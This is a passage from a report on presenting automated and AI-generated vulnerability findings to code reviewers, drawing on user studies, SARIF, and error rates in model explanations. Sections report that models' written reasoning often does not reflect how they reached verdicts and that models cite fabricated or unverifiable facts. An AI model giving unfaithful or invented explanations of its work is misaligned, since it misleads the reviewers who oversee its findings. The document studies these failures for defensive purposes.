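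For other flaws, the harm and the fix may both be on different lines from the one highlighted. *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, by Mamede, Campos and colleagues, gives the example of a C function that builds a password in temporary memory and returns a pointer to it. The memory becomes invalid when the function ends. CodeQL marks the return statement on line 7. The harm occurs on line 11, where another function tries to print the password, and the fix belongs on line 3, where the program should have reserved memory that lasts longer.

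### How SARIF records a finding

Many scanners can export their results in SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1.0 in March 2020 so that developers could combine results from tools with different output formats (OASIS, 2020). A SARIF file can hold all the code locations described above.

| What the reviewer needs | SARIF field | Invoice example |
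|---|---|---|
| Type | `ruleId`, which refers to a description of the rule | SQL injection, with CWE-89 among the rule's tags |
| Marked code | `locations` | `billing/invoices.py`, line 43, columns 23 to 73 |
| Path from source to point of harm | `codeFlows` | `web.py` line 19, `service.py` line 8, `invoices.py` line 43 |
| Other relevant code | `relatedLocations` | The nightly job's call to `find_invoice` |
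| Suggested change | `fixes` | Send the number separately |
| Version of the code | `revisionId` | The commit that the tool scanned |

What analysts see depends on the tool and the viewer. GitHub's *About SARIF output* says that CodeQL writes a single location for each result and that a path is optional. The copy of the SARIF schema on Hugging Face lets a tool grade each step of a path as essential, important or unimportant, so a viewer could hide the unimportant ones. But GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* does not list this grade or `fixes` as supported fields. GitHub also uses only the first entry in `locations`, and where space is limited it shows only the first sentence of the message.

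GitHub can hide an alert from the reviewer of the change that makes the code dangerous. Its check on a proposed change displays an alert only if the change contains every line the alert marks. Suppose `find_invoice` has existed for years with only the nightly job as its caller, and a developer now adds the public invoice page. The new page makes line 43 dangerous, but that line is not part of the change, so the check would not show an alert on it. The reviewer would have to look for it in the project's full list of alerts.

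Line numbers are also valid for only one version of the code, so OASIS wants the file to identify the scanned revision permanently. In Git, a commit identifier does this, but a branch name may not, because it always points to the branch's latest commit.

### DeepVulGuard: developers reviewing findings in their own code

In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) observed 17 professional developers at Microsoft reviewing AI findings about their own projects. The researchers had built DeepVulGuard, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code.

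A developer asks DeepVulGuard to scan a file or folder. CodeBERT, a small language model trained on 1.3 million CodeQL alerts, classifies each piece of code as vulnerable or not, marks the words responsible and assigns one of 27 vulnerability types. GPT-4 then reads the code, with a comment at the marked line, and checks whether the vulnerability is real. If it confirms the vulnerability, the editor underlines the marked words and lists the alert with a confidence score, and a chat panel shows GPT-4's explanation. The developer can ignore the alert or request a fix, which the editor shows as a comparison of old and new lines.

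Before the study, the researchers tested DeepVulGuard on SVEN, a benchmark with 380 examples of vulnerabilities from open-source Python projects. They counted an alert as correct only if it named the right vulnerability type and a line that the real patch had changed. By this standard, 80% of DeepVulGuard's alerts were correct (precision), and it found 32% of the vulnerabilities (recall). The researchers considered 80% acceptable because earlier research had found that most developers tolerate up to 20% false alarms.

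Each session lasted about 50 minutes, and developers spent an average of 28 minutes using the tool and thinking aloud. Participants had a median of 11 years of experience, and 56% had expertise in developing static analysis tools, so they knew more about static analysis alerts than most developers. Together they scanned 24 projects with over 1.7 million lines of code, and DeepVulGuard produced 170 alerts and 50 suggested fixes.

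The participants, excluding four who used CodeBERT alone, discussed 51 of the alerts that had passed the GPT-4 filter. They considered about nine of these (18%) useful. Another 51% were wrong because the tool lacked context, and 31% because it had flagged a harmless pattern as dangerous, such as a fixed piece of text as a password. One alert highlighted a line in a C# function that it said could redirect users to a malicious website. The developer knew that the web address came from a database the company controlled, so no attacker could change it.

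### Why precision fell from 80% to 18%

Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the benchmark and the participants' projects. SVEN contains Python code, but most participants worked in TypeScript or C#, which made up only 6% of CodeBERT's training data. Each SVEN example also fits within a single function, while in real projects, whether a function is vulnerable often depends on its callers or how the program runs.

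The base rate probably contributed too. If half the examples in a benchmark are vulnerable, a precision of 80% means the tool is four times as likely to flag a vulnerable example as a safe one. In code where one function in 20 is vulnerable, the same tool would have a precision of 4/(4 + 19), or about 17%. We don't know from the study how many of the scanned functions were vulnerable, so we can't say how much of the drop is due to the base rate.

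The 18% is also not a measured precision, because the developers judged their own code and nobody checked their verdicts independently. One developer agreed that a warning about sensitive data in a key file was a vulnerability but dismissed it because anyone who could read that file could already read many others. Nine alerts out of 51 is consistent with a true share of about 10% to 30%, and the real uncertainty is larger because several alerts came from the same project. Even so, no plausible correction would bring the figure close to 80%.

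### Reactions to each part of the finding

In the survey after the session, developers rated the usefulness of the alerts at 2.5 out of 5 on average and the fixes at 2. Nine of the 17 developers trusted the alerts, and ten would have kept using the tool. About 30% said they had lost trust in the tool because of frequent false alarms.

Steenhoek and colleagues also sorted what the developers had said about each part of the tool while using it.

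| Part | Favourable comments | Unfavourable comments |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 21% | 58% found the highlight incomplete, and 21% wanted the alert at a place where they could act on it |
| Explanation | 35% | 42% found it too long, 11% too general, and 11% inconsistent with the fix |
| Confidence score | 50% | 39% did not understand what it meant, and 11% saw a high score on a false alarm |
| Suggested fix | 44% | 39% found that it lacked context, 9% that it was too complicated, and 9% that it was only a placeholder |

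These percentages are shares of the comments about each part, not shares of the developers. One developer may have made several comments and another none, so the 58% does not mean that ten of the 17 developers disliked the highlighting. The totals may also be small, since 19 comments split eleven, four and four would produce the percentages for location.

Developers' complaints about location concerned what the tool underlined. CodeBERT underlined individual words or parts of words, and one developer who saw the underline start mid-word wondered whether it was on the wrong line. Others wanted the alert earlier in the program's flow. In a case involving a file path, one developer would have put the check where the program downloads or unpacks the file, so that every later step could rely on it.

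One developer reported reading only a line or two of an explanation. In another case, the explanation warned against a function that the suggested fix then used. Most of the favourable comments about the confidence score came from people who had used it to decide which alert to look at first.

The participants discussed 24 fixes and found six useful. Five would have worked but ignored the project's own functions or style, and another five left the vulnerability in place. DeepVulGuard inserted four into the file incorrectly. Two broke something else, and two contained instructions instead of working code. In one case, DeepVulGuard correctly warned about SQL injection in a function that deleted a chat room by its number, but the developer wanted the fix to be a simple check that the room number was numeric, or a call to one of the project's existing cleaning routines.

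### Which reactions depended on outdated models

CodeBERT and GPT-4 are both outdated, and the 18% would probably be higher with a current system. DeepVulGuard looked at one function at a time, and half of the discussed alerts failed for lack of context. An agent that can open other files, like those Xiong and Zhang tested, would probably avoid many of these errors. Fewer false alarms should also reduce the loss of trust. Fixes that overlook a project's own routines also lack context, and an agent that searches the project is more likely to find those routines.

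The complaint about length has continued with newer models, and Stenberg repeated it in 2026 about AI-generated reports to curl. A stronger model can be just as wordy unless the interface limits the space or the prompt asks for brevity.

Other problems could have been fixed without a better model. CodeBERT marked fragments of words, but the extension could have widened the highlight to the nearest complete expression. It could also have labeled the confidence score. The contradictions between explanations and fixes arose because DeepVulGuard generated them separately, and Steenhoek and colleagues suggest giving the explanation to the model that writes the fix. Fourteen of the 17 developers wanted the tool to scan in the background or whenever they built or saved a new version of the program, because they disliked stopping work to start a scan.

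To meet the request for a more useful location, the system has to trace the data back to its source correctly, and the screen then has to show more than the end of the path.

### SECGen: rearranging the report

Mamede and colleagues tested whether a clearer report of the same scanner's results helps developers. Their tool, SECGen, has OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite a CodeQL result under fixed headings. The top line gives the type, severity, file and line. The next part briefly explains what the problem is, where it is, why it matters and how an attacker could use it. The report then lists the code where the problem starts and where it does harm, followed by a suggested fix with reasons and the names of the tools that produced the report. A separate program checks that all required parts are present.

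The study had 25 participants, most of them graduate students. Fourteen had no security experience, seven had some, and four were experts. Each participant tried to repair three C programs of about 100 lines, using a report from SECGen for one, from CodeQL for another and from Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, for the third. All three programs had the same kind of flaw, the use of memory that was no longer valid.

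In the headline result, participants with SECGen reports needed only 67% of the time that participants with CodeQL reports did. This figure comes from a statistical model, which estimates that a correct repair took 211 seconds with SECGen and 105 seconds more with CodeQL. The standard error of the 211 seconds is 275 seconds, so the ratio is very uncertain. SECGen's reports also contained suggested fixes, which CodeQL's did not, and participants may have saved time by adapting a fix. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the headings.

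On questions about the vulnerability itself, participants with SECGen and CodeQL reports did about equally well. Those with Amazon Q reports did worse, but Amazon Q's reports were wrong about two of the three programs. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about how CodeQL reports affected the correctness of the repairs, so it is better not to rely on that comparison.

Some participants noticed that Amazon Q's reports were wrong. In the first program, only people with some security experience noticed, while four novices caught such errors after working with the SECGen and CodeQL reports. Those reports may have taught them what to look for. But the novices had also just spent two tasks on the same kind of flaw, and Mamede and colleagues say more data is needed before crediting the format for the improvement.

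The participants also said which parts of a report had helped them understand the vulnerability. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Part of the report | No security experience (of 14) | Some experience (of 7) | Experts (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Explanation in ordinary language | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Suggested fix | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Source and point of harm | 11 | 7 | 2 |
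| Severity | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| CWE type | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Nearly everyone valued the location, but the CWE type helped only seven of 25 participants. One complained that technical terms alone leave the programmer to search for the explanation. This is a reason to name the type in ordinary words and link the CWE number for people who want to look it up. Two of the four experts did not find the source and the point of harm helpful, but four people are too few to conclude much from, and an expert can find the path between them in a 100-line program without help.

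### Which steps of a path to display

A complete path can easily have dozens of steps. The Clang Static Analyzer, a free tool for C and related languages, explains each warning with notes along the path to the error. *GSoC2019 @ LLVM*, an account of a 2019 project to improve those notes, describes reports that lacked the information behind the analyzer's conclusion. Umann and Porkoláb (2025), in *Towards Better Static Analysis Bug Reports in the Clang Static Analyzer*, found that reports could flood developers with unimportant information and still leave out relevant code.

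Umann and Porkoláb then tested alternative reports in *Confirming the Impact of Warning Message Quality in the Clang Static Analyzer* (2026). They took five programs modelled on real bugs and prepared two or three reports for each, 13 in all. They generated some reports by running the analyzer with different settings and wrote the others by hand. Respondents from the telecoms company Ericsson and from C++ meetups saw one randomly chosen report per program and rated each step from 1 to 4. The survey received 64 responses.

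For a report with N steps, where sᵢ is a respondent's rating of step i, the score is

u = (s₁ − 2.5) + (s₂ − 2.5) + … + (s_N − 2.5)

A report with ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 2 therefore scores 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. In the comparison reported in detail, one version of a report had a mean score of −0.71 and the other 2.24 (p = 0.01). The effect size, Cliff's δ, was −0.52, so a random response to the higher-scoring version scores higher than a random response to the other about 76% of the time, counting ties as half.

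Reports got worse when the analyzer treated an irrelevant function as interesting or skipped a relevant one. They could sometimes leave out the notes leading up to the faulty function without getting worse. For low-level functions, respondents sometimes preferred a one-line summary to a walk through every step. In the invoice example, the call to `strip` deserves a note because a reviewer will want to know whether it makes the number harmless. A summary such as "removes spaces at either end and leaves all other characters" is enough, without stepping through Python's own code.

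The score adds up the steps, so each extra step rated 3 raises it by 0.5, even if the reader would have understood the report faster without that step. The survey measured how helpful people found each step, not whether they reached the right verdict about the warning.

### A specification for the type and location

None of these studies measured whether the way a tool displays the vulnerability type or code location affects how often reviewers confirm real findings and reject false ones. The following layout is therefore an inference from what developers said and why findings turned out to be false.

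> **SQL injection** (CWE-89): An outsider can add commands to a database query through the customer number in the web address.
>
> `billing/invoices.py`, line 43
> `db.execute(` **`"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = " + number`** `)`
>
> **Path** (two routine steps hidden)
> 1. `shop/web.py`, line 19: reads the customer number from the web address
> 2. `billing/service.py`, line 8: removes spaces at either end and leaves all other characters
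> 3. `billing/invoices.py`, line 43: joins the number to the query and runs it
>
> **Existing checks:** none found in the three functions on this path
> **Other callers of `find_invoice`:** `jobs/nightly.py`, line 12
> **Code version:** commit 4e1b9c2

The tool should name the vulnerability type in words and put the central claim in the first sentence, since viewing software may cut off the rest. It should highlight the whole expression that reaches the database. Highlighting only `number` would repeat DeepVulGuard's mistake, and highlighting the whole function would make the reviewer search for the problem.

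Clicking a step should open that line and the surrounding code next to the finding. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) describes CodeChecker, a viewer that lets users follow the path to a bug and highlights the important points along it. The two hidden steps in the example are plain function calls, but the reviewer should still be able to open them because the tool may be wrong about which steps are routine. If the best place to fix the flaw is not the highlighted line, the finding needs a separate link to that location.

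The tool should show the code of each existing check it finds, because a check can make a finding false. It should avoid summarising the check as "input is safe", since that can be wrong, as in Liu and Gao's tests. A reviewer who sees the code can at least verify the claim. When the tool finds no check, it should list where it searched. In the example it searched three functions, so it could have missed a filter that runs on every web request before `invoice_page` does.

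The list of callers shows the reviewer whether other routes lead to the same line. If the tool had flagged only the nightly job's route, the reviewer could see the public page in this list and realise that the finding was real. Some programs choose which function to call while they run, and a tool that only reads the code can miss those calls. For these programs, the list should carry a warning that it may be incomplete, so that a reviewer doesn't reject a finding just because no public page appears in it.

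## How often the model's explanation is wrong

An AI system can report a real vulnerability and explain it wrongly. For the finding in the web shop's billing code, there are three separate questions to ask:

- Is the verdict right? Can an attacker really add commands to the query?
- Are the explanation's claims about the code true? Does line 43 join the customer number to the query, and does the number reach that line without a check?
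- Is the explanation faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its verdict?

A reviewer can check the verdict and the claims by reading the code or trying the attack. The finding alone is not enough to check whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its verdict, because the finding includes no record of the model's computation.

### Explanations that are true but not faithful

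*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a test of faithfulness that replaces a statement in the model's written reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement didn't affect it. Another test plants a hint in the question and checks whether a model that uses the hint also mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 results in which reasoning models revealed the hint in only 1 to 20% of cases, and 2026 results in which the faithfulness of 12 open-weight models ranged from about 40 to 90%. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so these figures can't be applied to explanations of vulnerabilities.

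*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) examined the internal components of a small model, Gemma-2-2b, as it classified 472 samples of C and C++ code. The model relied mainly on components that recognise safe coding patterns, and it classified code as vulnerable when those components did not respond. Suppose such a model flagged the invoice query because it detected no familiar safeguard, then wrote that an attacker can add commands through the web address. That explanation would be true of the code, but it wouldn't describe how the model reached its conclusion. Larger models may work differently.

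An explanation that misstates how the model reached a finding can still be right about the finding itself, just as an analyst can flag a line on a hunch and then show that the attack works. But a careful-looking series of steps is no evidence that the model took those steps, so the reviewer has to check each claim against the code.

### A right verdict from a misleading comment

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example in C, slightly shortened here:

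```c
 5  void cache_remove(cache_t *cache, int key)
 6  { /* removes key from index only */ ... }
 7
 8  void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key) {
 9      entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
10      if (!e) return;
11      cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
12      if (--e->refs == 0) {
13          free(e->name);
14          free(e);
15      }
16      audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
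17  }
```

Each cache entry has a counter, `refs`, that tracks how many parts of the program still use it. Line 12 lowers the counter. If it reaches zero, lines 13 and 14 free the entry's name and then the entry itself. Line 16 then reads the name to log it, which is a use after free.

A model correctly reported a use after free in this code but gave the wrong cause. It said that `cache_remove` frees the entry on line 11 and that line 12 then uses it, but `cache_remove` only takes the key out of an index. The model had relied on an out-of-date comment on line 11 instead of the function's code. A second model, assigned to check the explanation, made the same mistake. In Liu and Gao's tests, false assurances led models to miss real flaws, whereas here a false comment led a model to explain a real flaw incorrectly.

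### Two experts read the explanations

Hu and colleagues had two security experts audit free-form explanations from four models. The models judged 64 pairs of functions, each with one function containing a use-after-free bug and its repaired version, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Verdict right | Flaw type right | Flagged both versions | Cited outside facts | Made unverifiable claims |
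|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 58% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% | 44% | 34% |

According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. That figure doesn't follow from the table, whose percentages appear to cover all answers, including those with wrong verdicts. According to the text, 55 to 61% of cited outside facts, such as CVE numbers and old bug reports, were also wrong. This is not an error rate for explanations, because three of the four models hardly ever cited such facts. Only Sonnet 5 cited them often, and 61% of its citations were wrong.

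Sonnet 5's numbers may explain the abstract. If 44% of its answers cited outside facts and 61% of those were wrong, about 27% of its answers contained a wrong citation. Another 34% made unverifiable claims, which adds up to 61% if no answer did both. The same sum for the other models is at most 28%. (The text also says that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, while the highest figure in the table is 58%.)

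A claim that can't be verified may still be true. Sonnet 5 declared one Linux kernel function safe because, it wrote, the kernel by convention always passes that function a valid object. Nothing in the code it received could confirm this, so a reviewer would need to look at the function's callers.

The models' mistakes about the type of flaw are more worrying. GPT-5.5 was right about 60% of all the functions and wrongly flagged 49% of the repaired ones, so it must have flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones. It named the right type of flaw for only 16% of the vulnerable functions. On these figures, it described the wrong kind of flaw in roughly three quarters of its correct alarms. The other models did no better.

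### Explanations that name the wrong cause

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could explain the root cause of 114 known vulnerabilities of 26 types, using the vulnerable and the repaired code for each. People with security expertise had checked the true causes. The models also received surrounding code, such as the functions that call the vulnerable one and the functions it calls. GPT-5 then compared each model's stated cause with the true one. An explanation failed if it gave a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable or check, left out an essential link, or offered only generic remarks. Minor errors did not make an explanation fail.

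Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) were based on wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% with a basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the vulnerability type to look for. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was correct. In a sample of 400 of its judgements, it was mistaken in 9% of the cases where it had judged the reasoning wrong and 1.5% of those where it had judged it correct. Correcting for these errors lowers the overall share only slightly, to about 29%.

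The 30.3% figure must include correct verdicts that repaired code was safe, since the basic prompt produced 1,172 correct verdicts but only 1,140 answers about vulnerable code. Security reviewers see only the alarms, and for some models the rate of wrong explanations among alarms was far higher. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

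Lu and colleagues sorted the faulty reasoning into 12 types. The examples from the web shop are invented.

| Group | Failure | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Wrong part of the code | The explanation discusses the page layout instead of the query. |
| Understanding code | Data flow | It overlooks a line that turns the customer number into a whole number. |
| | Control flow | It claims that a line runs when the program can never reach it. |
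| | Meaning within a function | It claims that `strip` removes quotation marks. |
| | Meaning across functions | It assumes that `load_invoice` checks who the user is. |
| Logic | Incomplete evidence | It lists every sign of danger and leaves out the check that prevents the attack. |
| | False cause | It blames a harmless feature that often appears near real flaws. |
| | Wrong premise | It assumes that attackers control the nightly job's records. |
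| | Contradiction | It states that the number is checked and later that it is not. |
| Text generation | Invention | It cites a function that does not exist. |
| | Far-fetched inference | It builds an elaborate attack on a weak clue. |
| | Repetition | It fills space with general security advice. |

For every model, the most common errors were misunderstandings of the code and faulty logic. Invented details were rarer, so checking that every function and line in an explanation exists will catch only a minority of bad explanations. The reviewer also has to look for what the explanation leaves out.

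In a separate test on 100 small programs, Lu and colleagues changed the code's appearance without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. With the basic prompt, these changes lowered the models' reasoning score by an average of 27 points. So a model may explain a flaw correctly in one file and wrongly in another that differs only in its variable names.

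### Why the studies report different error rates

The 60% and 30% figures can't serve as the ends of a range for a single error rate, because the two studies measured different things under different conditions. Hu and colleagues counted false or unverifiable statements, while Lu and colleagues compared only the root cause. An explanation that gives the right cause but cites the wrong CVE would count as wrong only in Hu's study. One that accurately describes a harmless line but blames it for the flaw could count as wrong only in Lu's. The models in Lu's study were also given more surrounding code, which left less reason to guess, and were tested on many kinds of vulnerability instead of one. Most of those models date from 2025 or earlier.

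Two other studies found far fewer errors. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote seven explanations for each of 30 functions in response to set prompts. One reviewer rated 205 of the 210 explanations fully correct, and the other rated 209. For a much smaller model, the counts were 122 and 138 of 210. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), where models saw code from several functions, human raters gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an average of 1.94 out of 2, and only 1.2% of its correctness ratings were zero. A good current model can apparently describe code accurately when it has the relevant functions and a specific question, but picking out the one cause of a vulnerability is probably harder.

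### Agents that read the whole repository

An agent with access to the whole project can look up what `cache_remove` does, and one that can also run the program can trigger the crash and see which line caused it. Tests on isolated functions may therefore overstate how often agents are wrong.

*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) gives an example where the extra files are essential. A Python function for publishing a draft document first checks that the user has permission to publish, so it looks protected when read alone. But the default rule gives everyone that permission, and the check does not cover the specific draft, unlike the checks in neighbouring functions. Any user can therefore publish someone else's draft.

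Sun and Meng's system uses one model to plan the investigation and a smaller one to search the repository. They compared it with the same planning models working on single functions, using 100 vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions.

| Planning model | Vulnerable functions flagged, function only | Of these, explained correctly | Vulnerable functions flagged, whole repository | Of these, explained correctly |
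|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 23 | 80 | 36 |
| GLM-4.7 | 54 | 29 | 59 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 31 | 53 | 36 |

When the models could read the repository, though not run its code, every model found more vulnerabilities and explained more of them correctly. But DeepSeek flagged 41 more functions and gave only 13 more correct explanations. Across the two settings, with and without the repository, between 26 and 55% of the correct alarms had flawed explanations. Even a plausible account of a different flaw counted as wrong. When their reasoning failed, the models often blamed "insufficient input validation", whatever the real flaw was, so a reviewer should be wary of that phrase when the input and the missing check aren't specified.

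Newer models do better but still misdiagnose flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 265 real code changes from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. All but seven of the changes had introduced a vulnerability; those seven were failed attempts at a fix. The agents could read the whole repository, and a finding counted only if it explained the root cause. The best of eight models, Grok 4.6, succeeded on 78% of the changes, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, on 32.5%. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported something in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. When Grok 4.6 reported anything on a change, it failed to explain the known flaw about 20% of the time; MiniMax M3 failed about 59% of the time. Some of those reports may describe other real bugs.

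One of the changes added nine lines to curl that left a request pointing to text in memory that the program frees when it closes a connection. All eight agents reported on the right file. Four described a memory leak (memory that the program never frees), and the GPT models described a logic error.

We still know little about agents that run the code. In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues tried Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents that fetched context from the repository themselves. The agents reached reasoning scores of 78% and 81%, but the paper does not break down the remaining errors. A successful attack would prove that a fault exists, but the written explanation of its cause could still be wrong.

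### Explanations that software can check

Hu and colleagues propose replacing free text with a structured record. The model lists the relevant objects and operations, the state of each object along every path through the code, the flaws it has identified and its verdict. It also has to state its assumptions about other functions. For a use after free, the model tracks whether each piece of memory is allocated or freed. Their software, VERA, then compares the record with the code. For the cache example, it works like this:

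| Part of the record | What the model entered | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and operations | `cache_lookup` supplies `e`, `cache_remove` frees it, and line 12 reads it. | The frees on lines 13 and 14 and the read on line 16 are missing. |
| States | `e` changes from allocated to freed in `cache_remove`. | Nothing in `cache_remove` frees `e`. |
| Flaw | Use after free | This follows from the states the model entered. |
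| Verdict | Vulnerable | This agrees with the flaw. |

Six of VERA's eight checks rely mainly on fixed rules. The other two use a language model to look for unsupported assumptions and for different names that refer to the same memory. To test the checks, Hu and colleagues inserted known errors into records written by Sonnet 5. The rules caught every wrong change of state, every reference to an undeclared path and every verdict that contradicted the rest of the record, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. They caught only 53 to 68% of the errors in the lists of objects and operations. For missing steps, the paper's results table gives a detection rate of 59 to 71%, but its text gives 91.5%. The detection rate for unsupported assumptions depended on the model doing the checking. It was 20 to 47% with GPT-4.1 and 90 to 100% with Mistral Large.

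In the paper's headline result, a model judging free text found no error in 87% of the cases where VERA's rules found a reasoning error. The paper counts all of these as errors that the model missed, but no person established whether VERA or the model was right, so any false alarm by VERA counts as a miss by the model.

VERA found errors about as often when the verdict was right as when it was wrong. In both groups, 39% of the records had a wrong change of state, and the verdict failed the consistency check in 64% of the records with right verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that analysts could use VERA to filter out hallucinated reports, but given their results, an automatic filter would discard real findings about as readily as false ones. It would be better to show the reviewer which claim failed, although warnings would soon lose their effect if they appeared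 on most findings.

The method covers five types of memory and resource flaws in C and C++. It reads only the code supplied to it, so it can't confirm what functions outside that code do. It also has little to check when a record has few entries. Something similar could work for SQL injection. The record for the invoice finding would state that the customer number comes from the web address, that line 8 of `billing/service.py` only removes spaces, and that line 43 joins the number to the query. The assumption that no filter runs before `invoice_page` would be listed separately. Software could check the three statements, leaving the assumption to the reviewer.

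Lu and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning as a graph in which every step names the earlier steps it depends on. One small model trained this way had a reasoning precision of 92%, compared with 52% when trained on ordinary step-by-step text. Its reasoning recall fell from 86% to 58%, so the clearer explanations came with more missed vulnerabilities.

### What a wrong explanation costs when the finding is real

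Disproving a finding's explanation usually leads to the right verdict if the finding is false, but it can lead to the wrong one if the finding is real. In the cache example, a reviewer would open `cache_remove`, look for a call that frees the entry, and perhaps search every function it calls. This would waste time, and the reviewer might then conclude that nothing frees the entry too early and reject a real vulnerability.

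Suppose a queue holds 200 real findings, and the explanations for 60 of them (30%) name the wrong cause. A reviewer who rejects half of those 60 because the explanation is wrong would lose 30 real vulnerabilities. The reviewer in this report's first example lost 20 for all reasons combined. The 50% rejection rate is an assumption, because these studies tested models, not reviewers.

A reviewer who confirms a finding without noticing that its explanation is wrong may send the developer to the wrong line. Lu and colleagues show a C function whose real flaw is a call to `strncpy` that reads past the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf`, and it described `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed this explanation would probably change `sprintf`, close the report and leave the vulnerability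 in place. In the curl example, a developer who believed the reports of a memory leak would look for a place to free the memory, but the program already frees it too early.

A reviewer should therefore not reject a finding just because its explanation is wrong. They should first check whether the reported type of flaw exists anywhere nearby. In `evict_entry`, this takes a minute, because the reviewer only has to follow the code from the frees on lines 13 and 14 to the read on line 16.

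## How explanations change reviewers' decisions

A written explanation can make a finding easier to check by identifying the relevant lines. It can also make the finding more convincing without giving the reviewer better reasons to believe it. The error rates in the previous section came from tests of models, so they don't show which effect is stronger. The experiments below tested people, but most participants were not security analysts, and only some judged security findings.

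### Four ways to show an explanation

| Design | What the reviewer sees for the invoice finding | Best case for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Always show | The explanation appears beside the code as soon as the finding opens. | The reviewer knows immediately which lines to check. |
| Verdict first | The type and location appear first. The explanation appears once the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. | The reviewer reads the code without the model's argument in mind, and any disagreement points to a possible mistake. |
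| On request | A one-sentence claim and the code path appear, with the rest behind a button. | Experienced reviewers skip text they don't need, and anyone who is stuck can still open it. |
| For and against | Reasons why the query is dangerous appear next to reasons why it may be safe. | The reviewer also gets the evidence against the finding, which a one-sided explanation leaves out. |

A team can combine these designs, for example by showing arguments for and against only on request.

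Asking reviewers for a verdict before showing them the explanation is an older idea. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied "cognitive forcing functions", interface steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, and concluded that such steps can reduce overreliance. Security review allows only a weaker version, because the finding is itself the AI's answer. Even with the explanation hidden, a reviewer who opens line 43 already knows that a model flagged it as dangerous. The reviewer also takes longer to trace the customer number without the explanation, and may be reluctant to give up a first verdict that turns out to be wrong.

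The other designs have drawbacks too. A reviewer in a hurry may confirm a finding from its one-sentence claim without opening the rest. A model that must generate arguments against every finding will also generate them against the real ones.

### Why higher acceptance is not better judgement

Bansal and colleagues asked whether explanations help a person and an AI system perform better together (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right, according to a summary of the study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026).

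Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of real findings and 15% of false ones, and a new explanation panel raises those rates to 95% and 30%. Discrimination, d', falls from about 2.32 to 2.17, and the criterion, c, moves from −0.12 to −0.56. The reviewer has become slightly worse at telling real findings from false ones and much more willing to confirm. The table shows the effect on a queue of 200 real and 800 false findings. Its last row shows the same reviewer without the panel, after being told to be less strict.

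| | Real findings confirmed | False findings confirmed | Real findings rejected | Confirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the panel | 180 | 120 | 20 | 60% |
| With the panel | 190 | 240 | 10 | 44% |
| Without the panel, less strict | 190 | 200 | 10 | 49% |

With the panel, reviewers catch ten more real vulnerabilities but also make 120 more false confirmations. That is a good trade only if a missed vulnerability is more than 12 times as bad as a needless fix. Even then, the instruction would be better, because reviewers would catch the same ten vulnerabilities with 40 fewer false confirmations.

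An experiment can detect this problem only if the AI is sometimes wrong and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong answers. Several of the experiments below fail to meet one of these conditions.

### People who could not check the answer

Palod and colleagues tested how well people judge an AI's answers when they cannot solve most of the problems themselves. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

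The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a separately written explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | d' | c |
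|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
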